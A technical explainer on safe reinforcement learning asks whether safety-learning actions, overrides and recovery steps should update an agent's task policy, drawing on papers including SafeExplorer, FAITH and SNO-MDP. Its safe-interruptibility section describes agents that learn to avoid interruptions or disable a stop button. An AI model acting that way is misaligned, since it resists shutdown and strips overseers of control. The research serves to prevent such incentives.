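# Leaving safety-learning actions out of policy updates in reinforcement learning: bias, soundness and sample efficiency

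## Actions taken to learn a safety constraint, and the updates they feed

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Often the agent must also respect a limit on, for example, temperature or distance from people. In many applications nobody can specify that limit in advance, so the agent has to learn it too, and it takes some actions only for that purpose.

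Suppose a delivery robot works on a loading dock that ends in a drop. The short route runs along the edge, where the floor slopes and is sometimes wet, and the robot has not yet learned at what slope its wheels lose their grip. It creeps a little way down, detects the wheels beginning to slip, and backs off. This test is very useful for estimating where the grip fails, but it is much less clear how it should affect the robot's policy for earning reward. The test took four seconds and delivered nothing, so a learning rule that treats it like any other step will make the robot less likely to go near the edge, even where its wheels would grip. If the robot happened to finish its delivery quickly afterwards, the same rule could instead teach it to creep towards drops habitually.

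The task policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, trained to earn reward. The constraint model is the agent's estimate of which states or actions are unsafe. A safety-learning action is one the agent chooses for what it reveals about the constraint, like the robot's test of its grip. The question is whether such actions should update the task policy too, or only the constraint model. Here, "withholding" means leaving them out of the task policy's updates, a practice with no settled name. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing two agents that differ only in whether the task policy learns from these actions, so the evidence has to come from related work.

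### Policies, values and where the data come from

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a transition as one recorded step (s, a, r, s′), made up of the state, action, reward and next state. A run of transitions is a trajectory, or an episode if the task has an end. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy. A Q function gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy.

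Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run it, look at the return that followed each action, and make actions with better-than-expected returns more likely. Q-learning and Sarsa learn a Q function instead. After each transition both move Q(s, a) a small way towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over every action available in s′
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent went on to take

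The difference matters a good deal in a standard teaching example, where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which sends it back to the start, and one time in ten it picks its move at random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent's random moves sometimes take it over the cliff. Sarsa settles on a longer path away from the edge because its values include the falls, and it scores higher during training. If the random moves fade out gradually, both methods end up on the shortest path.

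Exploration can therefore change the task policy unintentionally. The change is appropriate if the agent will still make a misstep one time in ten after training, since it should then keep its distance from hazards. It is a problem if the missteps come only from the training process and will stop when training ends.

Sarsa and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, are on-policy methods, which assume that the data came from the policy being trained. Q-learning is off-policy, and Murphy notes that off-policy methods can learn from actions selected by any kind of policy, including human demonstrations. The process that chose the actions is called the behaviour policy. Off-policy learners commonly store past transitions in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly.

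### A limit the agent has to discover

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, separate from the reward, and a ceiling on it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, give a simple version. The cost is 1 in a state of catastrophic failure and 0 everywhere else, and a failure ends the episode. The expected cost of a policy π, written V_C(π), is then its probability of failing in an episode. The agent looks for the policy that solves

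maximise V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ χ,

where V_R(π) is the expected return and χ is the highest failure probability the designer will accept.

A ceiling on an expected cost allows occasional violations. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a system that trains a simulated humanoid robot to keep clear of people, uses a stricter condition. It measures harm as a signed number, positive inside the forbidden region, and requires the peak over the whole future trajectory to stay at or below zero, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for one violation. Unlike a map of forbidden places, this condition also excludes states where a violation has not happened yet but no action can prevent it, such as when a robot is already sliding towards a drop. The constraint model therefore has to evaluate actions by where they lead, so it is often a Q function for harm, or "safety critic".

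How the agent can learn a safety constraint depends on the signal it gets. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent learning purely online, with only a yes-or-no report of failure, has to fail a few times. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) instead assumes a graded signal, a continuous cost that turns positive only at a failure, so that a learner can generalise from states it knows to states nearby. The robot on the dock has a similar signal because its wheels start to slip before it falls, which makes a deliberate test worth running.

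### Three sources of unusual data

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. Common exploration methods choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, and make no attempt to avoid danger. Deliberate safety-learning actions are more targeted. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), for example, the agent samples actions close to the threshold between safe and unsafe, because those are the most informative about how well the safety critic separates the two.

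A second source is overrides, which are actions that a person or a safety filter substitutes for those the task policy proposed. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any it cannot certify as safe. In the helicopter example from Amodei and colleagues, a hard-coded routine spins the propellers to gain altitude whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground, regardless of what the policy proposed. Learned filters can be gentler. The one in *FAITH* is trained to make the smallest correction that its safety critic will accept. Bharadhwaj and colleagues redraw actions from the task policy, up to 100 times, until the safety critic accepts one.

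The remaining source is a separate policy that temporarily controls the agent to gather experience. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning (2023)* uses an exploratory policy's Q function as its safety critic, which then protects the task policy during training.

Most published evidence concerns overrides and separate policies, and very little concerns deliberate tests. An argument in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) may help explain why. If an agent has a fixed policy and only has to learn where to correct it, its constraint model must exclude the unsafe actions that are closer to the policy's choice than the nearest safe action is, but it can be wrong about the rest. An agent that follows its policy, corrected by its current estimate of the constraint, will keep trying those unsafe actions until it learns to exclude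 them, so it needs no special tests. In a toy hovercraft problem with a one-dimensional state, 196 samples and four failures produced a policy that differed from the best safe one by 2% of the action range on average, although the constraint model still missed 43% of the safe set.

That result is less reassuring for the robot on the dock, because four failures near a drop would do far more damage than four failures in a toy problem. The argument also assumes a fixed policy, but a task policy changes during training, and Massiani and colleagues say that the set of actions to exclude changes with it. These limits don't rule out deliberate tests.

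Evidence about overrides and separate policies bears on those tests because, in all of these data, something other than the task policy chose the recorded action. A policy gradient computes how to change the probabilities of the actions in the data, assuming that the policy produced them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields (2026)* describes how safety filters create a mismatch between the actions that enter the gradient and the actions the robot executes. When a filter switches to a fixed fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the policy at all, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition (2026)* observes, so the agent gets little signal about how to avoid the next intervention.

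Deliberate tests therefore produce the same kind of error as overrides, but the size of the error may differ. Overrides happen where the task policy proposes a dangerous action, so the policy influences how often they occur. This influence is the concern behind work on safe interruptibility, which studies agents that learn neither to resist nor to invite interruption. Deliberate tests cluster where the constraint model's predictions are uncertain. A separate policy may also reach states that the task policy never would.

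### What a designer can leave out

The designer can withhold as little as a single transition. If the designer drops the step in which the robot tested its grip, the task policy learns from the rest of the episode, and the constraint model learns from all of it. This is easy in Q-learning, because each transition is a separate update. It is more complicated with a policy gradient, because the return that follows the earlier steps still includes the four seconds lost to the test, and the later steps start from wherever the test left the robot.

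In Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' simulated cart-pole and drone, control passes between a task policy and a safety policy within one episode. They know which policy chose each action, so they could have withheld the safety policy's steps from the task policy's updates. They keep every transition for the task policy, reasoning that the two policies' aims may complement each other.

Withholding can also cover a whole episode, and *FAITH* is the clearest published example. On some trajectories, Zhang and colleagues let a backup policy choose the actions with the lowest predicted harm. The safety critic relies on estimates for such actions and would otherwise have seen too few of them. These trajectories go into a replay buffer used to train the safety critic, the backup policy and the filter, but PPO never uses them to update the task policy.

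The ablation replaced the backup policy's trajectories with ordinary ones from the filtered task policy. The safety rate fell from 100% to about 84% on a simple braking problem, though the spread fits one bad run out of three better than a general decline. On a simulated car, it fell from 100% to about 98%. Returns fell slightly in both. This is some evidence that the backup trajectories help the constraint model. It does not show whether leaving them out of the PPO updates helped, because no version of the system included them in those updates.

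Safety learning can also take up a whole training phase. *Recovery RL (2020)* trains its safety critic and a recovery policy for 10,000 steps before the task begins. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues do the same in simulation, then freeze the safety policy and its critics. Overrides in the second phase update the task policy but not the constraint model, which is the reverse of withholding them from the task policy.

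This takes little engineering, since the two learners can draw on different stores of data. For on-policy task learners, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning (2025)* keeps a separate buffer of recent experience to train its safety model. Methods differ in which learner uses the older data. *FAITH* trains the task policy only on fresh data and the safety critic on a long history. *Learning to be Safe* trains the task learner on a large store of data and the safety critic on a small buffer from the latest policy. A likely reason is that safety critics can estimate different quantities. The critic in *FAITH* estimates the least harm that any later behaviour could achieve, and old data remain useful for estimating that. An estimate of how often the current policy will fail becomes outdated as the policy changes.

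### Three answers

A designer who has recorded the robot's test can handle it in one of three ways. The simplest is to leave it out of the task policy's updates, at whichever level suits the algorithm. This lowers sample efficiency, meaning the learner needs more environment steps to reach a given performance, because the robot still had to take the steps that the task policy doesn't learn from.

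Another option is to include the test step in the update but correct for how it was chosen, usually with an importance weight. This is the probability of the action under the task policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. If the task policy would creep down the slope 1% of the time and the robot's testing rule does so 50% of the time, the step counts 0.02 times as much as an ordinary one.

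The last answer is to treat the safety mechanism as part of the environment. The task policy proposes an action, and any change the filter makes to it counts as part of the environment's response. The data are then on-policy again, provided that the learning tuple (the transition as given to the learner) contains the proposed action. This works well for overrides but less well for deliberate tests, because the robot runs fewer tests as its constraint model improves, so the "environment" keeps changing while the task policy is learning.

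A designer can treat different data differently. In a single training run, Zhang and colleagues leave the backup policy's trajectories out of the PPO updates and treat the filter as part of the environment for all the data PPO does use.

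## The case for leaving these actions out of policy updates

A policy gradient assumes that the task policy chose every action in the data, so leaving out the robot's test removes an action that violates this assumption. A short calculation shows that the error from including it can be large enough to reverse what the agent learns.

### The gradient when a testing rule chooses some of the steps

Let π(a|s) be the task policy, with adjustable parameters θ, and let u(a|s) be the testing rule, which does not depend on θ. The testing rule picks the action on a fraction e of steps and the task policy picks it on the rest. If the learner updates on every step as though the task policy had chosen it, the average update in a given state is

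(1 − e) · E_π[∇log π(a|s) · G] + e · E_u[∇log π(a|s) · G],

where G is the return that follows the action, E_π averages over the task policy's actions and E_u averages over the testing rule's. The vector ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move θ to make action a more likely.

The E_π term is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by 1 − e. The E_u term, which is not a gradient of the task policy's return, makes the tested actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. It is therefore closer to imitating the testing rule than to improving the task policy.

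Take one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.8. The task policy is a softmax: it stores a number for each action, called a logit, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The logits start equal, so each action has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first action's logit slightly then raises the log-probability of the first action at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of the second at the same rate. If all the data come from the task policy, the expected gradient on the first logit is

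0.5 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.05,

and the better action becomes more likely. Now suppose the testing rule forces the second action on 30% of steps. The first action makes up 35% of the data and the second 65%, so the gradient becomes

0.35 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.085.

The learner now reinforces the worse action because that action turns up more often. More training doesn't help, since the gradient stays negative at any mix of the two actions, and the policy eventually stops choosing the better one. From a 50/50 start, the gradient turns negative once tests exceed one step in nine. Even with tests on only 5% of steps, the policy would settle at choosing the better action about 79% of the time. Dropping the forced steps leaves an even sample and restores the gradient to +0.05 per remaining step.

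The harm depends heavily on the algorithm. Most policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average return, before they update. With a baseline of 0.9 the two rewards become +0.1 and −0.1, and the gradient on the full data, tests included, is

0.35 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.05.

If the learner estimated the baseline from the mixed data, it would get 0.87 and a gradient of +0.0455, which is still close. The baseline helps because adding a constant to every reward changes the E_u term but not the ordinary policy gradient.

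A baseline does not always fix the problem, though. With a third action worth 0, equal starting probabilities and the policy's average reward of 0.6 as the baseline, the correct gradients on the first two logits are 0.133 and 0.067. When the testing rule forces the second action on 30% of steps, the computed gradients are 0.073 and 0.087. The second-best action now gets the larger update because its reward is above average and it appears so often.

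Deterministic policy gradient methods have a related problem. They add small deviations to the policy's action and observe how the return changes. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) points out that safety constraints restrict which deviations are possible, which biases the gradient estimate unless the learner accounts for the restriction.

The calculation above also leaves out the later steps, which start from wherever the test left the robot. Some indirect evidence that this matters comes from imitation learning, where a policy copies recorded actions instead of pursuing reward. In the simulated task in *RaC* (2025), ending an episode as soon as a human intervention finished gave better results for the amount of data than letting the policy carry on. The proposed explanation is that the later states reflect both the human and the policy, but the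 experiment did not test this separately.

### When dropping the steps is exactly right

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, prove that for one common arrangement, leaving out the other controller's steps gives the correct gradient, with no approximation. They study a robot whose task policy acts inside a designer-specified safe region, near an upright posture. When the robot leaves that region, a fixed recovery policy takes over until the robot is back inside or has fallen. Their theorem concerns the return of the two controllers working together, J_mix:

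∇J_mix = E[ Σ ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · R ],

where R is the return of the whole trajectory and the sum runs only over the steps at which the task policy acted.

The proof starts from the probability of a trajectory, which is the product of the starting state's probability, the environment's transition probabilities, the task policy's action probabilities and the recovery policy's action probabilities. Only the task policy's factors contain θ, so differentiating the logarithm of the product with respect to θ leaves only their terms. The gradient therefore doesn't require the recovery policy's action probabilities. This is convenient because many recovery controllers are deterministic and have no probability density to put in an importance weight.

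The same argument works for safety-learning actions that a separate rule triggers at random, as long as the agent records which steps were tests and the probability of a test doesn't depend on θ. It fails for a safety filter that reacts to the proposed action, because the task policy then influences how often the filter intervenes. It also fails if the task policy chose the test, for example because the designer gave it a bonus for informative actions. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, derives the error from masking steps that the policy produced. Masking them changes the objective unless they are uncorrelated with how well the trajectory went. So the case for leaving these actions out is strongest when something other than the task policy decided both when to test and what to do.

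Daneshmand and colleagues also ran what may be the most direct test of withholding, though it concerns overrides and not deliberate tests. They trained three simulated robots with PPO: HalfCheetah, which moves in a vertical plane, and two four-legged robots, Ant and Unitree's Go1. In each comparison, the two versions differed only in whether the recovery steps entered the policy-gradient update, and each version had ten runs. In one pair, both versions computed the value of each recovery from how it ended:

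| Robot | Mean reward, recovery steps left out | Mean reward, recovery steps included |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,608 | −552 |
| Ant | 460 | 382 |
| Go1 | 4,641 | 193 |

The Ant results are too noisy to show a difference. On Go1, including the steps also raised the number of falls during training from about 1,400 to about 117,000. A second pair added a separate loss that taught the task policy to copy successful recoveries. In that pair, leaving the recovery steps out of the policy gradient gave much higher rewards on all three robots. This is weaker evidence for withholding the steps entirely, because the task policy still learned from some of the recovery data.

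The collapse has a different cause from the one in the two-action example. PPO reuses each batch of data several times and weights each step by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent collected the data. The task policy would almost never have chosen most recovery actions, so their starting probabilities are tiny, and a small change in the policy can make the ratio enormous. The policy loss reached about 10⁷ when the update included these steps, compared with roughly 10⁻³ when it didn't. Deliberate tests could cause the same failure if they are very unlike anything the task policy does. Creeping gently towards the edge should do less damage, because the task policy might occasionally do that anyway.

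In another comparison in the same work, an "unmasked" variant earned more reward on every robot than a version whose only change was to leave the recovery steps out: 4,884 against 1,982 on HalfCheetah, 1,364 against 222 on Ant and 6,004 against 4,374 on Go1. This is weak evidence about the harm of including the recovery steps, because they had little influence on the policy gradient in either version. The unmasked variant paired the recovery policy's action with the recorded probability of the task policy's proposed action, so the ratios at those steps fell towards zero and PPO learned almost nothing from them. The comparison does show that leaving the steps out may not produce a good learner on its own. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that it helps in combination with their other changes.

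*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) provides more general evidence that a few records can limit PPO's performance. Its method estimates how much each record in a training round helped or hurt the agent's return, removes the harmful ones and repeats the round from the same starting point. This consistently improved the return. The method selects records by their estimated harm, regardless of what chose the action, so the results don't show that tests are harmful, but a designer could use the method to check.

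Some designers knowingly accept the mismatch. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) presents a method that intervenes while a model generates its training data, then applies the ordinary update to that data. The paper acknowledges that this does not give an unbiased estimate for the original policy, but argues that correcting for this could add enough variance to destabilise learning.

### How tests distort learned values

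Tests can also distort a learned Q function, much as the random moves did in the cliff example. Suppose the robot can choose between two routes, with no discounting. The short route yields 10 without a test, but it passes through a state where the testing rule takes over on 30% of visits, and those visits yield 0. The long route yields 8 and involves no tests.

On 70% of visits the next action, which Sarsa uses in its target, was to continue, worth 10, and on 30% it was the test, worth 0. Sarsa therefore values the short route at

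0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

and takes the long one. For Q-learning only the best action counts, which is to continue, so it values the short route at 10 and takes it. Q-learning has not ignored the tests. It has learned that testing in that state is worth 0, but this has no effect on the route's value because a better action is available.

Withholding the test transition would not fix the problem for Sarsa, because it only stops the learner from updating the value of the test itself. The distortion enters one step earlier, when the robot arrives at the state and Sarsa updates the previous action's value using the value of the test, so the designer has to change that earlier update.

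Q-learning's result also depends on an accurate record of what the robot did. If the learning tuple records "continue" on the visits when the robot ran a test, Q-learning will average the zeros into the value of continuing and also arrive at 7.

Policy gradients with the test steps removed make the same choice as Sarsa. The learner drops the test from the sum but still credits the earlier choice of route with everything that followed, including the zeros. This gives a correct gradient for J_mix, under which the short route is worth 7. Dropping whole episodes that contain a test would bring the estimate back to 10 in this example, but it can introduce other biases.

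Whether an estimate is unbiased depends on which return the designer wants to estimate. It could be the return the agent gets while the tests continue or the return it would get without them.

### Safe interruptibility

The classic argument for maximizing the return an agent would get without interventions comes from research on stop buttons. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or go out and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The designers still want it to go outside. But if the robot treats the shutdowns as part of the task, it has an incentive to stay in and sort, and a more capable agent might learn to disable the button.

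Their first step is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, instead of an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(s), a number between 0 and 1 that says whether to interrupt the agent in state s
- θ_t, an upper limit on the probability of an interruption at time t
- π_INT, the policy that the agent follows while interrupted

(This θ_t is unrelated to the policy parameters θ above.) If π is the policy the agent would otherwise follow, called the base policy, then the agent's actual behaviour is

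INT(π)(a|s) = θ_t · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ_t · I(s)) · π(a|s).

This has the same form as the mixture of a task policy and a testing rule, with e equal to θ_t · I(s). The designer can choose any I and π_INT, so a rule that tests the floor's grip qualifies as an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong make both depend only on the current state to simplify the proofs, but they note that most of their results don't need this restriction. This generality matters here because a constraint model's uncertainty depends on everything the agent has seen.

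The definition of safe interruptibility compares two futures. Let the agent run with interruptions up to time t, which produces a history h_t. Then suppose that no interruption ever happens again. Write V*(h_t) for the best expected return available from that point, and V^π(h_t) for what the base policy would earn. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, there is some sequence of limits θ_t rising to 1 for which

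V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. A weaker version requires only that the gap, averaged over time, goes to zero. Interruptions may distort the agent's behaviour early on, but the distortion has to fade.

A policy that is optimal given its interruptions can fail this test. Consider an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, the best policy visits both states and has a value of 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time, that policy has a value of at most 1.75, while staying in the first state has a value of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that accounts for interruptions therefore stays in the first state, where it is never interrupted, and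 its value remains 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum for as long as it runs.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, in the strong sense, under the standard conditions for its convergence. There must be finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with bounded rewards and suitable learning rates. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, despite the interruptions, while its base policy gradually stops exploring. The result holds because, as in the route example, Q-learning's target doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so interruptions affect how often it updates each value but not what that value converges to.

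Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense. Its values converge to those of the interrupted behaviour, and in the two-state example it learns to stay put. Safe Sarsa makes a small change to Sarsa's target, r + γ Q(s′, a′), by drawing a′ from the base policy regardless of the action the agent actually takes next, including one forced by an interruption. It converges to the same values as Sarsa would without interruptions and is safely interruptible in the strong sense. In the route example, it would value the short route at 10 once its own exploration had faded out.

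Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both update on every step, including the forced ones, and learn accurate values for the forced actions. They also stop interruptions from lowering the value of whatever led to them. These results therefore support the purpose of withholding more than the practice itself, and suggest withholding may be unnecessary for a Q-learner.

They also don't cover policy-search algorithms, the most popular family of methods, which adjust a policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether these algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. The *SafeExplorer* theorem doesn't resolve this, because its gradient is for the return with recoveries included.

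In theory, the results extend well beyond small tables of values. The last theorem concerns an idealised, uncomputable agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. That agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense if it explores slightly more often. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents learning together.

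### How often interruptions can happen

The proofs require θ_t to stay below 1 during learning, because if an interruption always happens in some state, the agent never learns what its other actions there lead to. Orseau and Armstrong give a sufficient schedule in which, after n visits to a state, the base policy explores at random with probability c/√n and the limit on interruptions, θ_t, is 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With m actions, the agent then tries each one with probability at least c·c′/(m·n) on that visit. The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the agent tries every action infinitely often.

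With c′ = 1, interruptions can't take effect at all on the first visit to a state. They can take effect at most 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. Lowering c′ to 0.1 raises the limit to 90% on the first visit and 99% after 100, but the agent then explores less in the states where interruptions happen.

This condition is a serious drawback for a stop button. θ_t is the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, so the guarantee requires the button to fail some of the time, most often while the agent knows least. Such failures are dangerous for a robot near a drop. The condition is much easier to meet for safety-learning actions, because skipping a test is not disastrous. A designer can leave a share of visits untested. A rule that tests on every visit to a state would be a problem, because the task policy would never learn what that state is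 worth without a test.

### When to plan for a future without tests

When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, announced the paper, it said that an agent that has experienced interruptions should act as though it will never experience another. For a stop button, this assumption is deliberately false, since people will go on pressing it. Acting on the assumption reduces the agent's reward, but is meant to remove its incentive to influence whether anyone presses the button.

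Many safety-learning actions do stop once the agent has learned what it needs. Once the robot knows where its wheels lose their grip, it stops testing, and the short route is worth 10 from then on. A task policy that has learned to value the route at 7 undervalues it for the job the robot will do after training. This is the strongest argument for keeping the tests from influencing the task policy, and it holds even if the learner's estimate of the return with tests included is perfect.

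The incentive argument also applies to a robot that avoids the slope because it gets tested there. Like the agent that never entered the second state, the robot will run fewer tests there. Its constraint model then stays uncertain about the slope, where the robot most needs data. Keeping the tests out of the task policy's values therefore protects both the constraint model and the task policy.

The aim is wrong when the safety mechanism will stay in place and the designer mainly wants the agent to perform well alongside it. If the tests in the route example were permanent, the short route's true value would be 7 and the robot should take the long one. Safety filters are the usual case. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that a task policy that does not account for its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, which the filter must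 override each time. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes the opposite risk, that an agent trained with a filter comes to depend on it, but this is not a problem if the filter stays on after training.

*SafeExplorer* gives an idea of how much the two aims can differ. By the end of training, HalfCheetah and Ant rarely needed the recovery policy, and switching it off made no measurable difference to their returns. Go1 still used it on about 5% of steps, and its return fell 11% without it, from 5,384 to 4,800. Daneshmand and colleagues intend to keep the recovery policy running after training, so the higher figure is the relevant one for them.

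The aim can also be wrong when the agent should prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that somebody switches off at 2am every night. The robot should not resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand. An agent that assumes there will be no further interruptions won't do this. The same applies to a delivery robot with a weekly brake test.

Orseau and Armstrong also make a more basic assumption, that the designers have specified the reward correctly, so the policy that is optimal without interruptions is also the one they want. This assumption fails for an agent with a separate, unknown safety constraint, because its reward may not reflect the drop until the robot goes over it. If the tests reveal that the slope is too slippery, the robot should stop using it, but a task policy shielded from the tests cannot learn this from its reward. The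 constraint model has to influence the robot's behaviour in another way, for example by vetoing actions or penalising them. Otherwise, withholding the tests from policy updates would leave the robot driving towards a hazard that its constraint model had already identified.

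## Learning the constraint first and the task afterwards

A constraint model that will block some of the robot's actions is most useful if it is ready before deliveries begin. In the strictest form of separation, the agent first learns what is safe, then stops testing and optimises its reward inside the region it has certified. Tests never interrupt a delivery, so they can't lower the value of a route, and no testing rule overrides the task policy while the agent learns that policy.

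The main two-phase methods all still use data from the first phase when learning the task. They can do this because they fit a model of the reward or the environment and plan with it, which doesn't require the task policy to have chosen the recorded actions. They are therefore good evidence about when to test actions for safety, but much weaker evidence about whether to leave those actions out of policy updates.

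### How a certified region grows

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) developed a two-phase algorithm for an agent exploring a map, such as a rover on Mars. The agent knows where each move will take it, but it doesn't know the reward r(s) or the safety value g(s) of a state s until it takes measurements. Every state it enters must satisfy g(s) ≥ h, where h is a fixed threshold. For the rover, g could be the negative of the slope, so steeper ground scores lower.

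Without further assumptions, the agent could not justify a first move. Wachi and Sui assume that the agent starts among states the designer already knows to be safe, and that g varies smoothly, changing by at most L per unit of distance. A measurement at one state therefore limits how unsafe nearby states can be.

The constraint model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses measurements in some places to predict values in others and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. For every state it gives a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), and from these the agent computes the interval

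μ(s) ± √β · σ(s),

where a larger β means more caution. The agent keeps only the overlap of all the intervals it has computed for a state so far. Call the lower end of that overlap l(s) and the upper end u(s). A second Gaussian process models the reward in the same way.

The agent uses these intervals to draw two regions. The pessimistic safe set contains the states it can certify. A state s qualifies if some state s′ that the agent has already certified satisfies

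l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between them. The agent must also be able to step to s from the old certified set and return to that set through safe states, because a safe spot with no safe exit would be a trap. The optimistic safe set replaces l with u, so it contains every state that might still turn out to be safe. Anything outside it is unsafe with high probability.

Suppose the robot on the dock measures its grip as a margin that must stay above zero and changes by at most 1 per metre. If the interval for the margin at its current position runs from 2 to 4, the robot can certify the floor up to 2 metres away, but it can't yet tell whether more measurements here would certify the floor between 2 and 4 metres away. If further measurements narrow the interval to between 3 and 3.5, the robot can certify another metre and rule out using this position to certify anything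 beyond 3.5 metres.

The first phase repeats four steps:

1. Recompute both safe sets.
2. Find the "expanders", which are certified states where a favourable measurement could certify at least one new state.
3. Travel to the expander with the widest interval, taking the shortest path through certified states.
4. Update the models of both safety and reward with the measurements taken on the way.

The basic version of the algorithm stops when every expander's interval is narrower than a tolerance ε_g. The agent then fixes the certified region and plans for reward inside it. It values each state at the upper end of that state's reward interval, so it still has a reason to visit states where the reward is uncertain.

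In this scheme, the agent takes safety-learning actions only in states it has already certified as safe. It measures carefully at the edge of that certified region, whereas the robot in the earlier example crept down the slope until its wheels began to slip. This works only with a graded safety signal, because a signal that records only whether the agent fell would provide almost no information in certified states.

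Under these assumptions, Wachi and Sui prove that the agent stays safe in both phases with high probability, and that its policy is close to the best safe one on all but t* time steps. The bound on t* grows with the size of the region the agent can safely reach and with the number of steps it takes to cross the map. It also grows with 1/ε_g², so halving the tolerance ε_g at least quadruples the bound. The result does not guarantee anything about reward during those t* steps.

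The guarantee also holds only if the safety function stays the same. The second phase doesn't expand or revise the safe region, so a robot that certified the dock on a dry day would still treat the slope as safe after rain.

### Stopping when more safety knowledge cannot raise the reward

An agent that certifies as safe every place it can will spend a lot of time on places it has no reason to visit. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test, Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety (ES²), that compares the certified region with what might lie beyond it.

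For the test, the agent builds an imaginary version of the problem that favours leaving the certified region. In this version, it can enter every state in the optimistic safe set. It sets each reward to the lower end of its interval inside the certified region and to the upper end outside. The agent then computes the best policy for this problem. If that policy never leaves the certified region from any state inside it, the agent stops exploring for safety.

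Suppose the robot can earn a reward of between 5 and 7 per step on the certified floor, and at most 4.5 on the floor it hasn't certified. The test uses 5 for the certified floor and 4.5 for the rest, so the best plan stays on the certified floor and the robot can stop certifying more. If the reward on the uncertified floor might be as high as 9, the robot continues certifying.

ES² preserves the guarantee of a near-optimal policy, but it can be slow to stop exploring because it assumes every doubtful state will turn out to be safe. A more practical version, P-ES², multiplies the value of moving to a state by the estimated probability that the state is safe. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on certified floor with a reward of 5 per step has a value of 50. If the estimated probability that the other floor is safe is 20%, a possible reward of 9 per step there is worth at most 0.2 × 90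 = 18, so the robot stops exploring. However, Wachi and Sui cannot guarantee that P-ES² finds a near-optimal policy. Neither version affects safety, because the agent enters only certified states.

They tested their algorithm, SNO-MDP, on a 40 × 30 grid made from real Mars elevation data, with slopes above 25° counting as unsafe and a randomly generated reward. They compared it with two earlier algorithms. SafeMDP expands the safe region without considering reward, and SafeExpOpt-MDP pursues reward while still learning about safety. The table gives the total reward over the episode, relative to that of an agent that knew the reward and safety of every state in advance.

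| Method | Relative reward |
|---|---|
| Reward and safety known in advance | 1.00 |
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

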